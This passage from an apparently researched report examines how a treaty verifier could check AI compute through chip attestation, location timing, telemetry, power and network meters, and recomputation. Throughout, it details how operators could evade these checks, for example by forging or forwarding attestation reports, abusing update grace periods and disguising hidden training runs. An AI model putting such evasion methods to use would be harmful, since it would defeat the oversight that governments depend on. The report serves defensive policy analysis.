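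The operator may learn of a flaw before the verifier does. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers, "who may be the attackers", have to be told before their customers so that the providers can install the fix. AMD released the first fixes for Fabricked about four and a half months before its public notice, and the microcode for StackWarp about six months before. In that time, an operator could study the updates to work out what AMD had changed, while a verifier that relied on public notices would not know about either flaw.

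A verifier could avoid this problem by always requiring the newest version, even if AMD had not explained it. But the verifier would need to know the version numbers, which AMD added to its StackWarp notice on 27 February 2026, six weeks after publishing it.

A strict rule would also catch many honest operators. For *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues collected BIOS updates from six computer manufacturers to see how quickly fixes were released. They found about 5,300 cases in which an update first fixed a particular SGX flaw on a particular product. The typical manufacturer released a fix 52 days after a flaw became public, with HP the fastest at 25 days and Lenovo the slowest at 125. Users would have installed these updates later still.

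Data centres should be able to install updates faster than this. Theobald notes that customers can load the StackWarp microcode without restarting the machine, and Intel now lets operating systems install some SGX updates that used to require a new BIOS. A verifier should also be sceptical of claims that a training run is too important to interrupt. Llama 3's training was interrupted frequently, which would have given its operator many chances to update at least some of the machines.

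Vendors also give customers time to install updates before attestation rejects their machines. Intel learned of a serious SGX flaw called ÆPIC in December 2021, and its discoverers published it in August 2022. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still rated affected machines as trusted, and Intel planned to wait until March 2023 before rejecting some of them. After van Schaik and colleagues raised the matter, Intel brought the date forward to November 2022, or January 2023 for some popular machines.

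They had used the delay to attack Secret, the blockchain network that gave every machine the same master key. They bought a server with a vulnerable processor, joined the network in the ordinary way and extracted the key. Secret stopped accepting new machines in early October 2022, soon after they reported the attack.

The freeze came too late for machines that had already joined. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the project's website, divides the attack into a preparation phase, which only required joining the network with a vulnerable machine, and an exploitation phase, which could follow at any time. Secret's developers estimated that 4 percent of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but the estimate excluded attackers who had prepared covertly.

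An AI operator could use a grace period in much the same way. If a verifier gave operators sixty days to install an update, a dishonest operator could extract its machines' keys on the first day, forge reports until the last, and then install the update. Under AMD's scheme, the stolen keys would then be useless for new reports, provided the root seeds were safe. But the verifier could no longer rely on any report from those sixty days, including those from honest operators.

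Rejecting outdated machines has drawbacks for the verifier too. CyberLink allowed its PowerDVD player to run on computers that Intel's service marked as out of date, presumably because many customers would not have updated their BIOS just to watch a film. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted attestation keys from one such computer with the Foreshadow attack, by then several years old, and used them to obtain keys for decrypting Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. A treaty verifier that rejected outdated machines would lose its evidence about what they were computing. Rejecting a large share of a state's data centres at once would also start a diplomatic dispute, perhaps only because an update was late.

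### Can a verifier simply refuse outdated versions?

A defender of attestation can reply that every complex system has flaws and that vendors fix them. A verifier doesn't have to trust the operator to install a fix, because the report shows which version the machine is running. In a notice about another flaw, which let administrators load malicious microcode, AMD says that a customer's virtual machine can confirm through the attestation report that the fix is in place. An operator that refused to update would fail attestation and have to explain why.

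Gloria Z adds that companies have a commercial reason to make this technology work, since Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use it to assure users that nobody can read their conversations with AI systems. AMD's response to Fabricked and StackWarp supports her argument. AMD fixed both flaws on every main server line it listed and published version numbers that verifiers could require. This approach works well against ordinary firmware flaws that researchers report, provided verifiers set short deadlines for updating.

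But the answer depends on the version number in the report being true, and the Milan result lets an operator choose that number. If a verifier requires firmware from this month, a Milan server running firmware from 2021 could still produce a valid report with this month's version number. AMD's notice on Fabricked gives a minimum version for Milan, but a report from a Milan machine can no longer prove that the machine meets it. Raising the minimum doesn't help, because anyone with the root seed can also derive the keys for future versions.

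The verifier would have to reject the whole Milan generation. This is feasible, since Milan is an older design and the certificates identify the chip. Rejecting a processor that operators had just installed in all their new data centres would be much more disruptive, because they would have to replace the processors or give the verifier other evidence.

The verifier also has to learn that a generation is compromised. AMD disclosed the flaw behind MilanLaunchy in 2021, but Shen and Qin did not show AMD how to exploit it until more than four years later. Verifiers had no good reason to reject Milan during that time. Shen and Qin had no special access to AMD's designs, which they describe as a black box, so a capable state could have made the same discovery in those years and kept it secret.

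*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls rollback protection, which stops a chip from returning to an earlier firmware version, a critical part of any firmware-based rules that change over time. Milan had no such protection for the firmware that MilanLaunchy exploits. AMD let the old version run and relied on the keys to show that it was running.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to confirm that the required firmware is present all the time, not just during checks. A counter in the hardware could record each firmware swap, or the verifier could send queries at random times and require fast replies. Both would hinder an operator that had not broken the chip, but an operator with the attestation key could sign a false counter value and answer the random queries just as quickly from another computer. The paper also proposes sensors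 outside the chip, such as electricity meters, whose readings would not depend on the chip's key.

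## A genuine report from the wrong machine or place

An operator may be able to deceive a verifier without forging a report, by forwarding a genuine one from another computer. The forwarded report has a valid signature, accurate measurements and the verifier's latest random number, but it describes a machine that isn't doing the work in question.

### The cuckoo attack

Bryan Parno described this problem in 2008 in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* and called it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. In his example, a woman wants to know whether her computer is free of malicious software. It has a security chip that can sign a report on the software the computer has loaded.

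1. She asks for a report and supplies a random number.
2. Malicious software on her computer intercepts the request and forwards it to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and runs only approved software.
3. The second computer's chip signs a true report about the second computer and includes the random number.
4. The malicious software passes this report back to her, and she concludes that her own computer is safe.

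All the cryptographic checks succeed. She knows that a genuine chip signed the report, but not which one. One remedy Parno discussed was for the manufacturer to put a code on the computer's case identifying the chip inside, so that she could compare it with the report.

Cloud customers have some protection against this attack because they send their work to the machine. The TEE can create a key pair and include the public key in its attestation report. The customer then uses that key to encrypt the data so that only that TEE can read it. Another machine could forward the report but not read the data. Sakurai explains that an attacker can defeat a well-built connection of this kind only if a private key leaks.

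An AI verifier doesn't have this protection, because it doesn't supply the work. The operator already has the training data, the code and the chips. It could train a model on one group of machines and answer the verifier's challenges from another.

In TEE.fail, one of the 2025 attacks on server memory, once Chuang and colleagues could forge a processor's attestation, they presented a genuine attestation from an Nvidia AI accelerator in a different computer as their own. They tested this on dstack, a software kit from Phala Network for running programs inside Intel TDX. A tool for hosting programmers' notebooks and an interface to a language model, both of which relied on dstack, passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection. The check did not establish that the accelerator was in the computer that presented the attestation.

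Nvidia has since started requiring location checks from some overseas customers. Those checks may show that a GPU is in the right country, but not which processor it is working with.

A report's origin can also be unclear when nobody has stolen a key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so customers can check that they have the version Google intended. But the author could run the same firmware on a TDX machine in a basement, and the attestation would look exactly like one from a Google data centre. When the essay appeared, Google did not sign anything tying a particular processor to its data centres, although it was reportedly working on this.

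### Vouching for particular machines

The essay distinguishes isolation and attestation, which chip makers supply, from custody, meaning who physically controls the machine and whether anyone can tamper with it. The repairs that followed the 2025 attacks are meant to add evidence of custody.

All of these repairs need a way to identify individual processors. Intel's certificates and AMD's attestation reports both contain a number that identifies the processor. The simplest repair is a list of approved numbers. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users could list processors known to be in physically secure places and refuse to send secrets to any others. Several blockchain projects were already introducing such lists.

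For many of these projects, this meant giving up open membership. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reviews the networks that published responses to the attacks. All of them either already had further controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

Somebody still has to decide which processors belong on a list. Amazon and Microsoft sign attestations for machines in their own clouds, which shows whose cloud a report came from. AMD lets registered cloud companies use a special attestation key for a similar purpose. Intel has a more open system called Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a server's owner signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new number, so old endorsements stop working. The essay describes Intel's tools as unreleased, but by September 2026 Sakurai reported that Intel was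 shipping them with its attestation software.

Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It works as follows:

1. The organisation that owns the machine reads the processor's number from data that the chip vendor has signed, or that the chip has signed with a key the vendor certifies.
2. The organisation puts this number in a certificate, signs it and publishes it.
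3. The verifier carries out an ordinary attestation and extracts the processor's number.
4. The verifier checks the organisation's certificate and confirms that the two numbers match.

Suppose an attacker has a TDX machine at home and wants to pass it off as a bank's. The attacker can attach the bank's published certificate to a genuine report from the home machine, but the processor numbers in the two will differ. Extracting the home machine's attestation key doesn't help, because Intel's certificate ties that key to the home machine's processor.

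TEE Anchor uses the processor's number because attestation keys change with each security update, and the organisation would have to reissue any certificates tied to those keys every time. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines. An organisation can also withdraw its certificate when it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip vendor.

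Proof of Cloud, an alliance that shares its name with the paper by Rezabek and colleagues, lets several independent organisations keep a joint register of processors and their locations. Human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a given processor, and members vote on additions to the register. The plan has three levels. The second would add cryptographic evidence using the paper's method, and the third would monitor machines continuously. According to the essay, only the first level was operating, and the public could not yet search the register.

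| Repair | Who vouches for the processor | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | Whoever keeps the list | Any processor with a reliable identifying number | Several blockchain projects have adopted lists |
| AMD's keys for cloud companies | AMD and the cloud company | AMD only | Available to registered cloud companies |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner of the machine | Intel only | Intel supplies the tools |
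| TEE Anchor | The organisation that manages the machine | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype |
| Proof of Cloud | Independent witnesses and a vote of members | Individually registered processors | First of three levels operating |

### When the endorser is the suspect

An AI verifier that relied on the operator's endorsement of its own machines would be reasoning in a circle, because it would still have only the operator's word that the building was secure. The endorsements would have some value, since an operator that had to register every processor could not borrow reports from machines outside the register. But if the verifier accepted a report from any registered machine, the operator could still borrow reports within its own fleet. Sakurai discusses a related problem, the diversion attack, in which an attacker redirects a connection from one TEE to another that runs identical software.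 He argues that this is a threat only if the second machine is exposed to physical attack. That is true for a hospital, which doesn't mind which secure machine handles its records, but a verifier adding up the operator's computing has to know which machine did which work.

The verifier could demand a separate report from every registered processor and every GPU. No machine could then produce another's report without that machine's key. To cheat, the operator would have to extract keys, defeat the software checks or do the forbidden work on unregistered hardware. The register would also need to record which GPUs belong with which processor, because listing only the processors would still allow the substitution that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated.

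Proof of Cloud comes closest to avoiding the circle, because its witnesses need not work for the operator. Under a treaty, the verifier could send its own witnesses. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that checking processors one at a time doesn't scale, but this objection is weaker for a few large data centres than for an open network with members everywhere. A team that could check 50 servers a day would take 40 working days to check the 2,000 servers in a training run the size of Llama 3's.

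The visit would establish only where the processors were that day. According to the essay, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, so the operator would need little time alone with a server after the witnesses left. The alliance's third level, continuous monitoring, is meant to deal with this kind of problem, but nobody has deployed it.

Governments can also pressure an endorser that is independent of the operator. The essay cites national security letters, which let the US government demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. It counts more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The author advises assuming that a TEE's guarantees have failed if a government with such powers can reach the machine and all its communications. That government could be a party to a treaty between states, and the other side would then have little reason to trust an endorsement from a cloud company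 on its territory.

Having operators in several countries run the same computation helps with half of this problem, because a single honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But each operator that holds a secret is another place it could leak from. A verifier that repeated part of a training run in several countries would get more reliable results, though the model's owner would face a greater risk of theft.

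### Timing a signal's round trip

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up once they leave the country. Location checks would not have to rely on the owner's word. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours checks based on signal delay, which are less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It finds that software alone could probably add these checks to chips in the near future, at fairly low cost.

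A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2*

The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip can then be at most

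*200 × 4 / 2 = 400 kilometres away*

The island of Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A faster connection would not help a smuggler, because even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 600 kilometres.

The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so as long as the chip's key is secret, the chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. A slow reply therefore proves very little. If congestion or an indirect cable route made an honest reply from Singapore take 20 milliseconds, the limit would rise to 2,000 kilometres and the check could no longer rule out Hainan.

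An extra delay of just a third of a millisecond adds about 33 kilometres to the limit. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that these checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not to reliably tell apart two data centres in the same city.

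Timing also locates the key rather than the chip. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could answer promptly while the chip worked in China. This would be a cuckoo attack with a stolen key, and more landmarks would not expose it. The check works best against a smuggler who has the chip but cannot extract its key.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also considers real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but that claim is harder to defend now that Nvidia's tracking software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The first objection still holds, because a company can rent a chip over the internet without moving it.

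CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) is the most detailed recent assessment. They consider it indisputable that people are diverting AI chips to unauthorised countries, including China, although nobody knows how many chips. They compared ways of checking a chip's location by whether a regulator could verify the result, how accurate and secure the method was, and whether the regulator could repeat the check.

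Their preferred system uses timed signals to locate chips and physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They judged timed signals more robust than other remote location methods, inventory software, video inspections, or asking owners to post chips in. They also rated physical inspections highly, but signals cost less and scale better to large numbers of chips.

CSET concludes that such a system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would help by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs. But it also finds serious shortcomings that were neglected in earlier discussions. CSET is more cautious than IAPS, and its conclusion is probably the better guide for policy. A chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or in China, and someone has to go and check which.

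CSET also recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. Under an AI treaty, the operator could not run them. But a landmark close enough to give precise results would usually have to be in the operator's country, where the verifier would need to protect it from interference. The system would also send signals only to chips that the verifier already knew about.

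### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would turn some of these ideas into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require chip makers such as Nvidia to include location technology in their products before exporting them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that exporters would also have to tell the government about credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

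Later versions of the bill gave the government more choice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips in foreign countries, using techniques that were feasible when the law took effect. The mechanism could be a timed signal, but also a periodic audit or inventory.

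Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive. The text would allow random inspections but not require them. The objection is sound, and it applies even more to an operator under a training limit, which would also have time to change what its machines were running.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Technology trade associations have also argued that the technology should be validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that nobody could meet this condition, because only deployment would provide evidence that the technology works at that scale. It adds that prototypes already work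 on Nvidia's H100, and quotes Nvidia as saying that software for checking location is "technically feasible to develop".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia went further in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, published on 12 November 2026. Foster said that when he discussed the bill's measures with Nvidia's representatives, they responded "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put anything in writing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

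Nvidia's later actions fit Foster's recollection, which would be weak evidence by itself because he supports the bill. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI computing, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect.

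This weakens the industry's claim that the technology is infeasible, but it doesn't show that the technology can withstand a determined owner. Fleet Intelligence runs on the servers of the customers it checks. A dishonest customer could try to falsify the data from those servers, but would have more trouble falsifying the delays. Chips that smugglers had already moved to undeclared buildings might never run the software.

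The bill gained support quickly in late 2026. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that lawmakers had moved in July to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the addition. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

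As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Congress still had to release and pass the annual defence bill, as it has every year for more than half a century. The version Faisal describes would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so chip makers may not have to use timed signals even if it passes. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, and someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect.

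## Work that no report mentions

A verifier may know where every registered chip is and trust every attestation report it receives, but still not know everything the chips have computed. An operator that wants to hide a training run can leave it out of its records, and so may not need to lie about it.

Gloria Z imagines a company that declares its data centre of 10,000 GPUs only runs certain finished AI models for users. The company keeps a log in which each entry gives a time, a server, and hashes of the model, the input and the output. A verifier would have to ask three things about the log:

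- Is each entry accurate? The company might name the wrong model or exaggerate how much computing a job took.
- Did the work follow the rules, for example by using an approved model with its safety filters on?
- Is the log complete, or did the hardware also do work that the log leaves out?

Attestation can help with accuracy and rule-following. If the measured program writes the log itself, the operator cannot make it write false entries without changing the program, and therefore its hash. The verifier can also read the program's source code to see whether it applies the rules.

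But a program can apply a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a TEE to prove that an AI agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. Their checks caught every attempt to alter the filter, the answer or the attestation. However, one of the filters they tested recognised only 54 percent of unsafe messages.

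### Why a cloud customer never had to ask about completeness

A hospital that rents a server wants its program to run correctly and its records to stay private. It has no reason to care what else the server does, and the server's other customers would not want it to know. Cloud attestation therefore covers one virtual machine rather than the whole computer.

The operator can still start a second virtual machine beside the declared one. The hardware isolates the two, so the approved program in the first cannot detect what the second is doing. The second could even be a genuine TEE with an accurate attestation report that the operator shows to no one. Its encryption, which is meant to protect data such as patient records from a cloud company's staff, would then hide a training run from an inspector.

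Nvidia requires all the GPUs on a host to belong to one confidential virtual machine, which makes this kind of sharing harder, but the operator could still run the two virtual machines at different times. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that attestation and confidential computing can verify a workload's origin and isolate it, but do not reveal how the GPU's resources are used.

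### One percent of 10,000 GPUs

Gloria Z shows how little undeclared work would break an agreement. In the example, each of the 10,000 GPUs performs 10^15 operations a second, and the operator hides 1 percent of their capacity. The limit is 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation.

*total capacity = 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second*

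*hidden capacity = 1% of 10^19 = 10^17 operations a second*

*time to reach the limit = 10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days*

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. It assumes that the GPUs always work at full speed, but in practice they spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the hidden run achieved 40 percent of full speed, it would take about 290 days. The calculation also ignores how the 1 percent is spread across the GPUs. Training a model on a hundred whole GPUs would be much easier than training it on 1 percent of every GPU's time, because the GPUs would then have to exchange data for the hidden run while the declared work was running.

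The result depends heavily on the limit. The same hidden capacity would take more than three years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about 32 years to reach 10^26. Operators with more or faster chips would need less time.

A verifier can turn the calculation around to find out how precise its accounts have to be. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 operations within a year, it would have to keep the undeclared share below

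*10^24 / (10^19 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 0.3 percent*

### Settings and changes that the hash does not cover

Attestation can also fail on accuracy and rule-following, because a program's behaviour depends on more than the software its hash covers. Suppose a program records every job only if a settings file tells it to. If the hash covers the program but not the file, the operator can turn the recording off and still produce the expected hash, without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography.

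The best-documented case is Private Processing, a WhatsApp service that uses AI models to summarise users' messages. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, runs the models in TEEs from AMD and Nvidia so that not even its own engineers can read the messages. Before launch, it hired the American security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. Six consultants spent a total of 12 working weeks on the review in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

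Two of the eight involved data that the measurement left out. The virtual machine read some settings from an unmeasured file, and a Meta insider could have used that file to make it run malicious code. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of these settings and checks their values. The virtual machine also relied on the host for tables describing the computer's hardware, so a malicious host could have described a fake device with access to the virtual machine's memory. Meta replaced the start-up program with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and included that hash in the measurement. Before these fixes, the attestation report would have looked normal during either attack.

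Other high-severity issues were in how the system checked attestation reports. It did not require a fresh report for each connection, did not verify the GPUs' attestation, and accepted the version the firmware reported without checking AMD's certificate. Meta fixed all three, although the certificate check would not help with AMD's compromised Milan processors.

Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all eight of low or informational severity. The full audit rates two of the partly resolved issues as high severity. Meta could not fully establish the origin and integrity of the processors that signed its reports, and outsiders could not rebuild all the software from source code to confirm that it matched the hash. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) is therefore slightly generous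 in saying that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that had compromised the service's privacy.

Even a hash of the right files can be ambiguous. Gloria Z warns that if a hashing method does not fix the order of a model's values, two very different models could have the same hash. Hess and colleagues found a related, low-severity issue at WhatsApp, where hashes of some private files did not reflect the files' structure. Meta left the issue unresolved, replying that the files could not introduce unmeasured code.

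Software can also change after the measurement. An attacker who takes over the operating system inside a running virtual machine can replace programs or settings that were correct at start-up. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, reduces this risk by measuring a settings file and the first program to run. That program enforces the settings, collects the GPUs' attestation reports and adds the results to the signed report.

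An AI verifier would have a harder job than WhatsApp's auditors. Meta wanted them to find flaws and gave them full access to the source code and to working machines. The auditors also judged the service by whether somebody would eventually discover malicious code in it. The prospect of exposure may well deter a company from reading its users' messages, but discovery could come too late to stop a forbidden training run.

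Even a perfect measurement would describe only the virtual machine that produced it. To find work outside that machine, the verifier needs compute accounting, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as non-trivial for most ways of classifying workloads.

### Counters on the chip

GPUs already report their power use, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. They then trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work, and it was right 98.2 percent of the time.

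Training leaves a strong trace because it takes about three times as much computation as inference (running a finished model) on the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of tricks for disguising training, such as mixing it with inference or slowing the chip down. A classifier usually still had a high detection rate when a trick was new to it, and the rate was at least 99.6 percent for training spread over several GPUs. The rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

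These results limit the kind of work an operator can hide, but do not measure how much. The classifier also mistook other work for training 3 percent of the time. In a data centre of 10,000 GPUs that did no training, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms at each check, three times the number of GPUs in the hidden run that Gloria Z describes. Repeated checks would clear some of them, but perhaps not a legitimate job that always resembled training.

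The nine readings do not expose the model's weights or training data. More detailed counters can expose them, and Gloria Z mentions an attack that used performance counters to extract secrets from a TEE. A bigger weakness is that the readings come from the operator's own chips. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the system is protected against false readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, say that the tamper-resistant hardware and firmware this requires do not yet exist.

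### Power meters

A meter on the power cable can belong to the verifier, and its readings do not pass through the operator's chips. Every operation uses energy, so the verifier might hope to work out the number of operations from the energy used.

Kimpson and colleagues show why this works poorly. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On Nvidia A100 GPUs, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The verifier has to allow for the higher figure. An operator can do its declared work at the lower one and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit operations, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules:

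*hidden operations per declared operation = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.1*

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. With both limits, and some allowance for uncertain idle power, the meter could miss hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100 percent because capacity here means the chip's 16-bit speed, and an A100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

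This worst case gives the operator every advantage at once, which may be impossible in practice. But in an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without using more energy than honest work could have.

The verifier can reduce the uncertainty if it knows more. Each row of this table adds to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows besides the energy used | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
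|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy that the declared work uses when the verifier repeats it on its own hardware | 34% |
| That hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two AI workloads the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| That the chip was in use throughout, so its idle power was not that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

To get the uncertainty down to 34 percent or less, the verifier must also know the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet observe in a way that resists tampering. Without it, repeating the work leaves the uncertainty at about 100 percent. Even 5.9 percent is nearly six times the hidden share in Gloria Z's example, and an operator who hid that share of the work on 10,000 GPUs could reach 10^24 operations in about 20 days. The researchers measured individual GPUs using the chips' own energy counters. A meter outside the chip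 would add uncertainty, because it would have its own errors and would also pick up cooling equipment.

Power readings are much better at revealing what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that took ten million readings a second from the power supply of one Nvidia H200. A detector using these readings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. After learning from other disguises, it caught at least 99 percent of training under three of four new ones.

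*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learned what declared inference and idling looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the short samples of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

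It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is very good for one GPU, but at the same rate 10,000 GPUs would send the verifier more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also warns that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine the method, and an operator with something to hide would have a reason to tamper with them.

Operators may not allow probes this close to their chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work in which observers recovered the design of AI models from a GPU's magnetic emissions. A meter for the whole building would reveal less about any one model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that such a meter could still detect training in which the GPUs work in step, because their power use rises and falls about once a second as they alternate between computing and communicating. It also finds that hiding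 this pattern is expensive. These results come from a simulated data centre and still need to be confirmed in a real one.

All these detectors depend on training looking different from inference, and Ansari expects that difference to shrink. An agreement that also limited inference would need another way to find undeclared work.

### Network meters

A training run that spans many servers must move large amounts of data between them. Meters at the edge of the building would miss most of this traffic, but could restrict training data coming in and a finished model going out. Meters between servers could show that machines with supposedly separate jobs were working together. They would reveal the volume and timing of the traffic, but not the contents of encrypted traffic.

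Recording the traffic would provide stronger evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later show how its declared work accounts for that traffic. The verifier would hold only hashes until it asked about a particular job.

### Memory and timing challenges

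The verifier can also test a chip by setting it a task with a deadline. If an operator says that a model fills a GPU's memory, the verifier can ask for a calculation that requires all of the model's data. If the operator had replaced the model in memory with something else, the GPU would have to fetch the data from slower storage and would answer late.

Monfared and colleagues tested this idea along with three kinds of computing puzzle. A puzzle takes longer to solve if the GPU is also doing other work, so a late answer may be a sign of a hidden job. The verifier chooses random puzzles, which reveal little about the operator's model, and does not have to trust the GPU's firmware.

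A quick answer limits what the GPU could have been doing at that moment, but not what it did a minute earlier. More frequent challenges would leave fewer gaps, but they take computing time away from the declared work, and some of the puzzles use a lot of power. An operator might also pass a puzzle to an idle, undeclared GPU nearby. Monfared and colleagues tested the measurements alongside realistic workloads, including language models, but describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

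### Repeating a sample of the work

An operator can hide work by overstating how much compute its declared jobs used. If it claims that a job occupied 100 GPUs for ten days when the job took only nine, it can use all 100 for undeclared work for a day. Rerunning a random sample of the declared work can expose such claims, as well as false entries about the model or data.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed a way to do this without revealing the model to the customer who is checking:

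1. During training, the provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. It saves the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
2. Afterwards, the customer chooses some of the blocks.
3. A TEE on the provider's side repeats those blocks and checks that the results match the saved values, apart from small rounding differences.
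4. The customer learns only whether they matched.

In tests on several open models with real TEE hardware, the system slowed training only slightly. But the tests covered inference and fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, not training a frontier model from scratch. The design also assumes that nobody can break the TEE, even though an AI operator would have it in its own building. The alternative is to repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

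Repeating the jobs an operator recorded can show that they needed the time claimed for them, which limits how much time hidden jobs could have used. But it cannot detect a job the operator left out of the record.

### Combining the checks, and finding unregistered chips

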